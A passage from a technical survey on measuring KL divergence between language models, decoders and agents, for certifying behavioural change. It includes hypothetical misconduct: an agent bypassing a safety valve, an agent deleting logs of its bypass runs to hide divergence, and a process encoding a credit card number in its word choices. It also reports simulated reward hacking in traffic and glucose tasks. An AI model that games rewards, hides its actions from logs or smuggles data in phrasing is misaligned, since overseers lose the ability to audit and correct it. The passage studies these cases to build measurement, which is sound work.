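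The KL divergence between two truncated processes can be infinite in both directions. With top-k 2, the base can only repair or replace, while the bypass-favouring process of the first section, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, can only repair or bypass, so each can produce something the other cannot. This can also happen with a single model under two different truncation rules. Top-k 20 allows unlikely tokens that top-p removes where the model is confident, but top-p may allow hundreds of tokens where the model is unsure. With two top-p thresholds on one model, the divergence is finite in at least one direction, because the smaller set always lies inside the larger.

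### Finite estimates of the wrong number

Software seldom prints "infinite" in these cases. The k3 estimate is r − 1 − ln r, with r = P(y)/Q(y). Zhang and Ba list it as unbiased, but truncating Q makes it biased. When Q is P truncated to 90% of its probability, r is 0.9 for every sampled token. The true KL is 0.105 nats per token, but k3 gives 0.9 − 1 + 0.105, or 0.005. Over 1,000 tokens it gives 5 nats instead of 105. The error is easy to miss because every token gives the same value, so there is no sampling noise. In general, k3 is too low by exactly the probability that P gives to tokens Q cannot produce. The plain log ratio, k1, is correct here.

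k1 must be computed from the probabilities the decoder used. According to Wang and colleagues, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, by default returns the probabilities from before truncation. With those, the ratio r is 1 and all three of Schulman's estimators give zero.

The same mistake can make an infinite divergence look finite. The true KL between the two top-k processes (k = 2) is infinite in both directions, but an engineer who samples plans from the truncated bypass-favouring process and scores them with both models' untruncated probabilities gets 2.25 nats.

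### How training systems handle the mismatch

In reinforcement learning, one program usually samples texts and another computes their probabilities for training. If only the sampling program truncates the distribution, the model trains on texts drawn from a different distribution than the one used to compute their probabilities.

DeepSeek (2025) dealt with this in DeepSeek-V3.2 by recording which tokens survived truncation at each step and applying the same "sampling mask" to the model being trained, so that sampling and training use the same set of tokens. DeepSeek wanted to keep top-p because it stops training from rewarding extremely unlikely tokens, and found that combining top-p with the mask kept the model's language consistent.

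*Stale but Stable* (2026) describes the same remedy but instead switches truncation off during training, which is simpler. The remaining KL divergence between its trainer and sampler was about 0.001 nats.

Recomputing the mask is less reliable than recording it. When Wang and colleagues recomputed it in the training program, 0.06% of sampled tokens fell outside it, because the training and sampling programs round numbers differently. That is about one token in a 1,700-token text, and a single such token makes the log ratio infinite. They avoided the problem by always adding the sampled token to the set of allowed tokens.

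Importance sampling doesn't repair truncation, since no weight can bring back tokens that never appear. The exact weight for each surviving token is the total probability of the tokens kept, which averages 0.99, so weighting hardly changes anything. Wang and colleagues found that such weights left 98% of the mismatch's effect on the model's randomness in place. In uncorrected runs that counted unfinished answers as failures, a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 46% to zero in 50 steps. Accuracy reached 69% after 100 steps in runs where the trainer rescaled its probabilities over the surviving tokens. Of 55 public training recipes and reports that disclosed their sampling settings, seven had an uncorrected mismatch.

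Even when the sampler and the trainer share a mask, what a KL penalty measures depends on whether the mask also applies to the reference model. If the reference keeps its full distribution, the k3 estimator is too low on average by the reference's probability outside the mask. If the reference is masked too, k3 is an unbiased estimate of the KL between the two truncated distributions. That KL would be zero for an untrained model sampled with top-p at 0.9, because it excludes the change caused by truncation.

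### Conditioning and masking give different distributions

A grammar also removes outputs, but its effect depends on whether the program applies it to whole texts or single tokens. Exact conditioning restricts the base to valid outputs and keeps their relative probabilities. Its KL from the base is −ln P(valid), as for rejection sampling in the previous section. This is the lowest KL that any distribution over valid outputs can have.

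Most constrained decoders instead work token by token. They remove the tokens that would make a valid ending impossible, rescale the probabilities of the rest and pick one. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed that this can distort the distribution badly. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, work through a small version of that paper's example. The base distribution is uniform over the 32 five-bit strings, so each has probability 1/32. The grammar accepts 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1.

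| | Probability of 00000 | Probability of each string starting with 1 | KL from base, nats | Max-divergence, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditioning | 1/17 | 1/17 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Token-by-token masking | 1/2 | 1/32 | 1.39 | 2.77 |

Both first bits can lead to a valid string, so masking picks each half the time. After a 0, it has to write 00000. The extra 0.75 nats is the KL of the masked distribution from the conditioned one. Park and colleagues use this relation, which holds for any grammar:

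KL(masked‖P) = KL(masked‖conditioned) − ln P(valid)

The distortion can be far larger with a real model. Park and colleagues asked Mixtral, an open-weight language model, for a binary string ending in 1, and its string ended in 1 about 90% of the time. When they enforced the same grammar by masking, only 30% of the strings did. In their illustration of the model's probabilities, the base model writes exactly 00000 about twice in ten billion attempts, while masking produces it half the time, a log ratio of nearly 22 nats. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that masking commits to a beginning even when nearly all of its likely continuations are errors. Masking would produce the valid continuation just as often if it were even rarer under the base model.

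This matters for safety because exact conditioning makes an output at most 1/P(valid) times as likely, while masking can exceed this limit even if every step looks harmless.

To sample from the conditioned distribution, a decoder would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the base, sampling freely after that token, produces a valid output. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that masking gives the exact step only if this chance is the same for every allowed token. Otherwise, the KL between the masked and exact steps is at most the log of the ratio of the largest chance to the smallest. In the five-bit example, the chances are 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, so the bound is 2.77 nats, while the actual KL is 0.75 nats.

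Computing these chances exactly is infeasible for text, but programs can estimate them. Park and colleagues' algorithm learns from the dead ends in its earlier samples and eventually converges to the conditioned distribution, though sometimes very slowly. On one programming task, 1,588 of its 2,000 samples were correct, against 12 with masking. On another, where it had barely converged, 69 were correct, against 363 with masking. Özgü and colleagues train a small model on 1,000 unconstrained samples to predict validity from the state of the parser, the software that checks the grammar. This reduced the KL from the conditioned distribution by a factor of four to five compared with masking. It slowed generation by at most 25%, while Park and colleagues' method was up to 20 times slower than masking.

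An operator who keeps using masking can still measure the masked distribution's KL from the base. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the log ratio at each step is −ln of the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. Summing these over each text and averaging over texts generated with the mask gives an unbiased estimate. In the five-bit example, 00000 contributes four steps of ln 2 and the other strings contribute nothing, so the average is 1.39 nats. The same paper reduces this KL by letting the model write an unconstrained draft first, which makes valid tokens more likely. But its figures then measure KL from the model conditioned on the draft, which is a different base.

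### Finite alternatives and their price

An infinite KL correctly shows that the process produces outputs the base never does. But KL is infinite both for a process that leaves the base's support once in a billion outputs and for one that always does. The table below gives several finite alternatives for the truncated bypass-favouring process, which bypasses 62.5% of the time and otherwise repairs. The base is the top-k 2 decoder, except in the second row.

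| Quantity reported | Value |
|---|---|
| KL from the truncated base | infinite |
| KL from the full base model | 2.48 nats |
| KL from the truncated base with a 1% uniform floor | 3.16 nats |
| KL from the truncated base with a 0.01% uniform floor | 6.04 nats |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.39 nats |
| Total variation | 0.625 |
| Share outside the base's support, and KL of the rest | 62.5%, and 0.68 nats |

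The easiest remedy is to specify the decoder along with the model. *GrammarRL* (2026), for example, defines the model it trains as the whole grammar-constrained process. Taking the full model at temperature 1 as the base removes the infinities, but then truncation alone can add 100 nats over a long text. This base also changes what the comparison means. If customers have only used the model with top-p at 0.9, their experience is weak evidence of how often the full model causes harm.

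A uniform floor mixes the truncated base with a uniform distribution over all V tokens, which gets a small weight ε at each step. Every token then has a base probability of at least ε/V, so the ratio of its output probability to its base probability is at most V/ε. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and ε at 1%, the log ratio is at most 16.1 nats per token. This gives the certificate the known maximum it needs, but that maximum is 16,100 nats for a 1,000-token text, so the certificate still requires a large sample.

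The floor raises the KL by at most −ln(1 − ε) per token, which over 1,000 tokens is about 10 nats at ε = 1% and 0.1 nats at ε = 0.01%. But lowering ε from 1% to 0.01% nearly doubles the reported KL in the table. A company could get almost any figure by choosing ε, so a regulator should fix it in advance. The altered base also produces random tokens, about ten per 1,000 at ε = 1%, and nobody knows from experience how often such a base causes harm.

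Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KLs of Q and P from an even mixture of the two, never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), and total variation never exceeds 1. Both therefore stop distinguishing between processes once texts get long. If top-p keeps 90% of the probability at each of 50 steps, the total variation between the truncated and full models is already 0.995, although the KL of the truncated model from the full model is only 5.3 nats. Both measures also give weak guarantees about rare harms, since a total variation of 0.001 is compatible with a harm's probability rising from one in a million to one in a thousand.

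Separately reporting the share of outputs that fall outside the base's support loses the least information. The probability of any given harm under Q is at most that share plus the probability of the harm among the remaining outputs, which an ordinary divergence bound can limit. The share is also easy to certify. If none of 10,000 texts sampled from Q contains a token that the base's decoder would have removed, then with 99% confidence at most 0.046% of Q's texts contain one.

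For long texts, an examiner should report the share of tokens outside the base distribution's support as well as the share of texts, because if one token in 1,000 is outside, 63% of 1,000-token texts will contain at least one. The check also needs some tolerance for rounding. At the 0.06% per-token rate that Wang and colleagues saw between two programs running the same model, 45% of 1,000-token texts would fail a strict check even if the model had not changed.

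## Should divergence be measured over tokens or over meanings?

Every divergence over texts so far treats two plans as different outputs even if they differ only by a comma. Suppose the base always advises repairing the pump, using one of ten equally likely phrasings, and the process always uses the same one. That phrasing is ten times as likely as before, so the KL over token sequences is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The advice never changes, so the KL over meanings is zero.

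Sorting texts by meaning is a map, so by the data processing inequality the KL over meanings is never higher than the KL over tokens. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, use the chain rule to give the exact difference:

KL over texts = KL over groups + average KL within groups

The average weights each group by its probability under Q. In the example, all 2.30 nats are in the second term.

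Token KL can be infinite even when two distributions produce the same texts with the same probabilities. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) gives an example with four token sequences, two of which decode to text A and two to text B. One distribution uses only the first sequence for each text, and the other uses only the second. They share no token sequences, so the token KL is infinite, yet both produce A half the time and B half the time.

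An upper limit on divergence over tokens therefore applies to every grouping of outputs, including groupings nobody has thought of yet. *Anchored Decoding*, for example, keeps a language model within a chosen information budget of a safer model trained on permissively licensed text. A limit of this kind on whole token sequences also covers the group of all close paraphrases of a protected passage. But a large token KL doesn't show that any meaning has changed.

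Wording can easily dominate KL measured over tokens, so a penalty on that KL can restrain wording more than content. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the token KL of a passage grows with its length, while a decision made at a single token contributes only one term. If the wording of a 500-token plan shifts by 0.01 nats per token, it adds 5 nats, while moving a single repair-or-replace decision from even odds to 99% repair adds only 0.64. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that this affects training. When a model earns reward for agreeing with its own most common answer, shifting the short final answer incurs a smaller token-level penalty than shifting the long reasoning before it.

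### Grouping by entailment

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers that imply each other. They wanted to find questions to which a model gives arbitrary answers:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Ask a second language model whether each new answer implies, and is implied by, the first member of an existing group. If so, add it to that group. Otherwise, start a new one.
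3. Estimate each group's probability from its members' probabilities or from its share of the sample, and compute the entropy over groups.

The result, called semantic entropy, predicted wrong answers better than entropy over token sequences. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it ranked a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for token-sequence entropy. To estimate KL rather than entropy, an examiner would sort outputs from Q and P into the same groups and compare the share of each distribution's outputs in each group. Counting outputs is safer than using token probabilities as Farquhar and colleagues do, because they adjust the token probabilities for length, which changes the probabilities of the groups.

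Grouping errors can raise or lower the estimate. In one of their examples, the judge separated answers that gave a launch date as "1998" from answers that gave the exact day, although the difference probably didn't matter. If the base gave each version half the time and the process always gave the exact day, this split would add 0.69 nats of apparent change in meaning. Merging answers that differ in meaning can lower the estimate and even hide a change completely. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) describes the same two errors for entropy.

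If the judge's errors are random, with rates that depend only on an answer's meaning, they act as a noisy map and can lower the KL over meanings but not raise it. If the errors depend on phrasing, a change of style can look like a change of meaning. Judges make enough errors for this to matter. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with a human's on three measures of agreement, where 1 is perfect. Two entailment judges and an embedding method all scored between 0.60 and 0.89.

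Grouping answers by meaning doesn't always help, even for its original purpose of spotting errors. When *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact matching with a small entailment model on two sets of short-answer questions, every method based on agreement between answers became 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points worse at spotting errors. For short answers, exact matching may already group most paraphrases correctly, so the entailment model mainly adds mistakes.

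### Grouping by embedding

The nearest-neighbour and kernel methods described earlier work on embeddings directly, whereas MAUVE (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) clusters them first. It takes about 5,000 texts from each of two sources, embeds each text with GPT-2, and divides the embeddings into 500 clusters. For each source, the share of texts in each cluster forms a histogram. MAUVE then computes the KL of each histogram from a range of mixtures of the two, which keeps the values finite, and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1, with identical distributions scoring 1.

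MAUVE scores for GPT-2's text, measured against human-written web text, were 0.94 with top-p sampling, 0.88 with plain sampling, and only 0.02 when the model always chose the most likely token, which produces repetitive text. MAUVE had a rank correlation of 0.95 with human ratings of how natural the texts seemed, compared with 0.83 for the best alternative.

Pimentel and colleagues found that these good results came from the clusters, not the mixtures. Every divergence they tested agreed better with human judgement when computed over clusters than over whole texts. The cluster KL was also a poor approximation of the text KL. Removing every "a" and "the" hardly affected the cluster-based scores, but shuffling the sentences did.

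What the clusters miss depends on the embedding. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, replaced ten consecutive tokens in paragraphs of about 256 tokens with random ones and recomputed MAUVE:

| Position of the random tokens | GPT-2 embeddings | RoBERTa embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
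| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

MAUVE uses the embedding at the last token, and GPT-2's embedding there mostly reflects the text just before it. If a process started putting gibberish at the beginning of every plan, MAUVE with GPT-2 would show almost no change. When Pillutla and colleagues compared ordinary models and decoders, the two embeddings gave almost identical rankings, but that agreement on ordinary cases is not evidence that either embedding would detect an unusual change.

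The MAUVE score also depends on the number of clusters and samples, so *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) recommends using it only for comparisons. Raw KL between histograms has the same problem. With 5,000 texts from each source and 500 equally likely clusters, two identical distributions would appear about 0.1 nats apart through sampling noise alone. *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* (Liu, Pillutla and colleagues, 2021) shows that smoothing the counts reduces errors from clusters that a sample has missed.

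### Grouping by outcome or structure

An examiner can instead group outputs by what they do. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) defines a program by its input–output behaviour, so two pieces of source code that compute the same function count as one program, even if a language model gives them different probabilities. An examiner could similarly group plans by whether they bypass the valve, or by their ordered list of actions.

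Measures of meaning can detect changes that measures of wording miss. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed several versions of a model through training. In one version, the reinforcement-learning stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as probability concentrated on the dominant correct strategy. Across the training stages, a measure of diversity in wording stayed level or rose while diversity in meaning fell. *BODHI* (2026) compared four reinforcement-learning models with counterparts trained by distillation. All four had less diversity in the meaning of their next steps, and for three of them the difference was greater in meaning than in syntax.

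Grouping by structure requires deciding when two steps are the same, and small differences can accumulate. *GraphPO* (2026) merges reasoning steps whose embeddings have a similarity above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, and step A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in one group, but the similarity between A and C could be as low as 0.62. GraphPO's analysis therefore has to assume that all the steps in a group have similar chances of leading to success. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) bounds how often an agent's actions disagree when it chooses twice, independently, from the same state, under the related assumption that entailment sorts the actions into well-defined classes.

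### The probability of a group

A language model can compute the probability of one token sequence in a single pass, but the probability of a group of sequences is the sum of the probabilities of all its members. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) notes that computing this sum exactly is impractical at scale, even when the group contains only the different tokenizations of one string.

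*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple kind of group, the near-copies of a memorized passage. For a 50-token passage and a vocabulary of 32,000, more than 10¹² sequences differ from the original in at most two tokens, which is too many to sum their probabilities one by one. The group's probability can be estimated by sampling instead, but if it is 0.001, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples.

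Their method searches for the most likely members instead. At each step it extends 20 partial texts with each of the 40 tokens that top-k sampling allows, then keeps the 20 most likely results. At the last step it keeps all 800 and adds up the exact probabilities of those within five token edits of the original. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of generating any text that close to the original, and computing it takes roughly as much compute as drawing 20 samples.

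For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B generated the exact text with probability 0.143 and either the exact text or a near-copy with probability at least 0.716. Suppose a developer adds a filter that rejects only the exact text and draws again. The token KL of the filtered process from the original is 0.15 nats, but at least 67% of its outputs are still near-copies. For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from the book reached a probability of 0.001 only when near-copies were counted, and 1,289 of these had zero probability of appearing word for word.

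Calculating an upper limit on a group's density ratio requires an upper limit on its probability under Q and a lower limit on its probability under P. The search gives a good lower limit. A version of it also gives an upper limit by adding the probability of the partial texts it discarded, but Cooper and colleagues found that this upper limit is often loose. The search also relies on a few texts holding most of the group's probability. A 50-token text with a probability of 0.001 needs an average probability of about 0.87 per token, which is typical of memorized text but not of a maintenance plan that the model could phrase in many ways. For such plans, sampling and counting is usually the only practical option.

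Some groups are structured enough that their probabilities can be summed exactly. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) shows how to compute the probability that a model writes a number in a given range. For a flow rate between 350 and 649, every number that starts with 4 or 5 is in the range, so the model's probabilities for those first digits cover 200 numbers. The whole range takes seven terms instead of 300, and a range of d-digit numbers takes at most 2d + 1.

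### What a grouping can hide

Variation in wording can be harmful. If a process can choose among ten phrasings in each of 16 answers, its choices can encode a 16-digit credit card number. Encoding the same number every time produces a token KL of 36.8 nats and a KL over meanings of zero.

A grouping can also treat a dangerous change as a paraphrase. Two long repair plans may have nearly identical embeddings even if one leaves out the step that cuts the power. A strict entailment judge should separate them, but Farquhar and colleagues note that equivalence is harder to apply to long passages, which may agree only in part. For biographies, they split each text into factual claims and checked them one at a time. Doing the same with plans would miss dangerous combinations. Suppose the base opens the inlet valve in half of its plans and the drain valve in the other half, but never both. If the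 process opens both in half of its plans and neither in the rest, each valve still opens in half of the plans, so comparing claims one at a time would show no change.

*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the KL penalty in training with one that is smaller for moving probability between similar tokens than between dissimilar ones. Its models did better than KL-trained ones on summarization and dialogue. But embeddings often place opposites such as "open" and "close" near each other, so a penalty based on them could penalize a dangerous substitution only lightly.

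Certificates over coarser groups need fewer samples but cover fewer kinds of change. Suppose the base bypasses the valve in exactly 1% of plans, and a regulator finds 120 bypasses in 10,000 plans from the process. With 99% confidence, the process's bypass rate is between 0.9% and 1.5%, so the KL over these two groups is at most about 0.001 nats. In the earlier section, the limits on estimation error alone were 7.5 and 13 nats for 1,000 kinds of plan and the same sample size. But the two-group certificate covers only the bypass rate, so it would be the same if the process had removed the power cut-off step from every repair plan.

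The regulator also has to choose the groups before seeing the samples used for counting. Otherwise, the company could propose groups that merge exactly the outputs that changed. MAUVE forms its clusters from the texts it compares, so a certificate based on it would need a separate set of texts for counting.

Labelling errors raise the limit further. If engineers read 1,000 randomly chosen plans that the software labelled as safe and find no bypass, up to 0.46% of such plans could still be bypasses, at 99% confidence. The process's true bypass rate could be nearly 2% instead of 1.5%. A token-level limit requires neither grouping nor labelling, so a regulator should prefer one if it is small enough to be useful. If that limit is too large, certifying the rates of specific harms gives narrower but more informative guarantees.

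## How is divergence measured for agents in a random environment?

An agent acts in steps and sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. At the pumping station, it might read a pressure sensor, open a valve and then check the flow. The probability of a whole run depends on the probability of each response from the sensor, the pump and the staff, which usually nobody knows. Estimating the KL divergence between two agents doesn't require knowing these response probabilities, as long as both act in the same environment.

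*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes a run, or trajectory, as alternating observations and actions: o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁ and so on, where o₀ is the task. Let hₜ be everything up to and including observation oₜ, and let W stand for the environment's probabilities. Then

Q(run) = W(o₀) × Q(a₀ | h₀) × W(o₁ | h₀, a₀) × Q(a₁ | h₁) × …

The base agent has the same formula with P in place of Q. In the ratio Q(run)/P(run), every W term appears above and below the line and cancels. Only the action probabilities remain, so

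KL(Q‖P) = Σₜ E[KL(Q(·|hₜ) ‖ P(·|hₜ))]

where the average is over runs of the agent Q. By the data processing inequality, this total also limits the divergence between outcomes, such as whether the station floods, even though nobody can compute the probability of a flood.

### A worked example with a tool call

Suppose an agent first decides whether to read the pressure sensor, and then whether to repair the pump or bypass the safety valve. The base agent reads the sensor in half of its runs and a tuned agent in 80%, which adds 0.19 nats to the tuned agent's KL divergence from the base. A quarter of the readings are high. After a high reading, the base agent bypasses the valve with probability 0.1 and the tuned agent with probability 0.5, a KL divergence of 0.51 nats. Otherwise the two agents have the same choice probabilities. The tuned agent gets a high reading in 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of its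 runs, so the total is 0.19 + 0.2 × 0.51 = 0.29 nats.

An engineer can estimate this number without knowing how often readings are high by averaging the log ratios of the tuned agent's actions over many runs, because high readings occur in those runs at their true rate. But the result applies only to this sensor. With a sensor that always reads high, the same two agents are 0.60 nats apart, the most that any sensor could produce. If a developer limits the KL at each step after every possible history, not just on average, then the total KL in any environment the agents share is at most that limit times the number of steps.

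The sensor's reading stays in both models' input, but its tokens must be left out of the sum because the models' predictions don't affect the sensor. A language model can compute a probability for any token in a transcript, including tokens it didn't write. Suppose the base model would predict a high reading with probability 0.5 and the tuned model with probability 0.9. Adding the log ratios of the readings gives −0.55 nats, which is impossible for a KL divergence. Using exact next-token sums instead gives 0.59 nats, which is too high.

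Developers also have to leave out the environment's tokens in training. *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model* (2025) sums KL over reasoning and action tokens and excludes observations. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends marking the agent's own tokens segment by segment during the run and having the software check the marks before training. In a *Tool-Star* (2025) experiment, the reward of a 3-billion-parameter model with several tools collapsed to −1 when tool outputs were included in the training loss, although earlier work with a single tool had found otherwise.

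The sum of log ratios has to include the agent's reasoning tokens, even though only the action at the end of each response reaches the environment in the setup of *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026). Once the reasoning includes the decision to "bypass the valve", both models will almost certainly write the bypass command. The log ratio of the command alone is therefore near zero, and it misses any difference in how likely the two models were to reach that decision.

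### When the environment terms do not cancel

The base and tuned agents may face different environments, for instance because the base ran in a simulator. If 5% of the base's readings are high, against 25% of the tuned agent's, the difference in readings adds 0.18 nats, and a divergence summed only over actions is too low by that amount. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that users and tools often change between training and deployment. An agent can also change its own environment by leaving files or valve settings that persist into the next run.

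Facts that neither agent can see, such as a worn bearing, don't complicate the measurement because, given the same history, they affect both agents' observations in the same way. Memory that an agent keeps outside the log, such as private notes, causes the same problem as hidden reasoning. Logging the notes and including them in the sum gives an upper bound on the divergence.

The average also has to be over the tuned agent's runs. The base reads the sensor less often, so averaging the step-by-step KLs over its runs gives 0.26 nats instead of 0.29. The error can be far larger if the base rarely reaches the situations where the agents differ. Reweighting the base's runs would correct the error, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the divergence.

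Finally, some actions change what the log contains. Suppose the tuned agent deletes the log of every run in which it bypasses the valve after a high reading. Those runs have the largest log ratios, and the average over the remaining runs is only 0.10 nats.

### The effect of length

Suppose a run has 100 steps and the agent is 0.05 nats from the base at each. The total is 5 nats. For changes this small, chi-square is usually about twice the KL, or 0.1 per step, but it compounds instead of adding up. Chen and colleagues show that if the one-step ratios are independent and have the same distribution, then

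1 + χ² of the run = (1 + χ² of one step)^T

where T is the number of steps. The left side is the second moment of the density ratio, meaning the average of its square over runs of the base. For 100 steps it is 1.1^100, or about 13,800. Steps in real runs depend on one another, but in many such processes the growth is still exponential.

This weakens guarantees about rare harms. By the chi-square bound in the first section, the probability of a one-in-a-million harm can rise to at most 0.03% in a single step and about 12% over the whole run. A KL limit of 5 nats would allow 41%. Dong and colleagues trained robot controllers with a limit of 0.5 nats per decision, which allows 50 nats over 100 decisions.

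Measuring the KL still takes only a modest number of runs. If the steps are independent, the log ratio of a 100-step run has a standard deviation of about 3.2 nats, so averaging it over 1,000 runs of the tuned agent gives the total KL to within about 0.1 nats.

### Three levels of weak support

Someone who has only the base's logs is in a harder position. Chen and colleagues organize their survey around "weak support", their term for the ways in which samples from one process can fail to cover another. They distinguish three levels:

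- **Missing support:** the tuned agent does things that the base never does, so the logs can at best give bounds on the results.
- **Thin overlap:** the ratio exists but has no maximum, and estimates become more variable with every step.
- **Singular trajectories:** the two distributions over whole runs have nothing in common, even though the distributions at any one moment may overlap. Diffusion samplers with unequal noise are an example.

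According to Chen and colleagues, people often mistake missing support for thin overlap and cap the largest weights. Capping makes the estimate look stable but doesn't supply the data missing from the logs.

According to the survey, language-model agents have problems at every level. A deployed agent may use tools in ways the logged agent never did. Weights for long conversations vary so much that developers instead compute ratios for single tokens, turns or responses, and each choice measures something different. At the third level, Chen and colleagues point out that transcripts never show what the user intended. This problem seems less serious than true singularity, because hidden intentions cancel if both agents serve the same users, just as the worn bearing does.

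### Comparing the states that agents visit

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proposed avoiding the growth with length by reweighting single steps instead of whole runs. The weight is the ratio of how often the two agents visit a state (the situation at one step, such as the pressure and valve settings) and take a given action there. This ratio has to be estimated because it depends on the environment's unknown probabilities. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) found that, for runs of finite length, reweighting single steps can have a higher variance than ordinary importance sampling.

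The distribution over visited states and actions is the occupancy measure:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr[sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. Picking one random moment from a run is a map, so the KL between occupancy measures can't exceed the KL between runs. It can be much lower. Suppose runs last 10,000 steps. The base floods the station in one run out of 100, for 100 steps, while the tuned agent floods it in every run, for one step. Without discounting, the station is flooded for an average of one step in 10,000 under both agents, so comparing time spent flooded shows no difference.

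This gap does not arise for text. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a token-level version in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so the state contains the whole history. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove in *Correlated Proxies* that when the state contains the whole history, the occupancy KL equals the discounted sum of the action KLs.

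### Occupancy and reward hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that in other environments, occupancy is the better guide to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward used in training (the proxy) but badly on what its designers wanted (the true reward). They assume that the two rewards have a correlation r over the states and actions the base visits. The correlation may break down elsewhere, so they penalize the chi-square divergence between occupancy measures. They prove that

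true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r

where each gain is the improvement over the base, in standard deviations of that reward under the base. With a correlation of 0.8, a chi-square of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.375.

They also prove that no penalty on the average divergence between action distributions guarantees this in every environment. Their proof relies on small changes with permanent effects. Suppose an agent can permanently shut down a pump, and its probability of doing so at each step is 1% under the base and 2% after tuning. With γ at 0.99, the discounted share of time that the pump is out of service rises from 50% to 66%, although the action KL averages only 0.001 nats per step. But the discounted total is 0.13 nats, and it does limit the occupancy KL. The theorem therefore counts more against averaging over steps than against action KL itself.

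The experiments used simulators. In traffic control, the proxy was average speed, and without a penalty the agent learned to park on an on-ramp so that highway traffic could speed past. In glucose monitoring, the proxy rewarded saving money on insulin, and slightly lower doses took patients far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

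| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato-watering grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-square | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| State chi-square | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| State–action chi-square | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| (Base agent) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |

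Penalizing states and actions together beat both action penalties in every environment. Penalizing states alone did worse than either action penalty in traffic, where it barely improved on the base. Choosing the best penalty strength requires the true reward, which developers don't have in practice. In traffic, reducing the state–action penalty to a quarter of its best strength brought the hacking back, with a score of −54.

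To estimate the occupancy ratio, Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier to tell one agent's states and actions from the other's. In the glucose simulator, the classifier's output was close to the exact log ratio. A few extreme values can dominate the chi-square divergence, so the researchers clip the penalty and discard the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating the divergence. These steps steady training, but a certificate would have to account for the discarded values.

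Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, question whether any penalty strength can separate hacking from real improvement. In four small grid environments, they checked whether some strength would rank an agent trained on the true reward above both a safe reference agent and a hacking agent. When the agents chose actions by a softmax rule, which gives higher-valued actions higher probability, such a strength existed in all ten training runs in one environment and in none in the other three. When the agents took the highest-valued action except for 5% random choices, it existed in 0% to 60% of runs, depending on the environment. The best legitimate strategy may be as far from the reference agent's behaviour as the hack is. However, the test covers only three fixed agents, and training with a penalty might produce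 a fourth that improves a little without hacking.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation. Their tighter bound raises the guaranteed gain in the earlier example from 0.375 to 0.46, and their agents had higher worst-case rewards in five environments. Both guarantees require that, in every state, the agent takes only actions that the base sometimes takes there. The correlation does not limit how bad the true reward for other actions can be. If the agent takes one of them, the chi-square divergence is infinite, but a classifier trained on samples will still give a finite estimate.

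## What can an outsider learn about a model through its API?

Suppose the pumping station's operator now buys its maintenance plans from a company that runs the model on its own servers. The operator sends a prompt through the company's API, the interface that customers' software uses, and gets back a text, sometimes with a few probabilities. How much the operator can learn about the divergence depends mostly on which probabilities the API returns.

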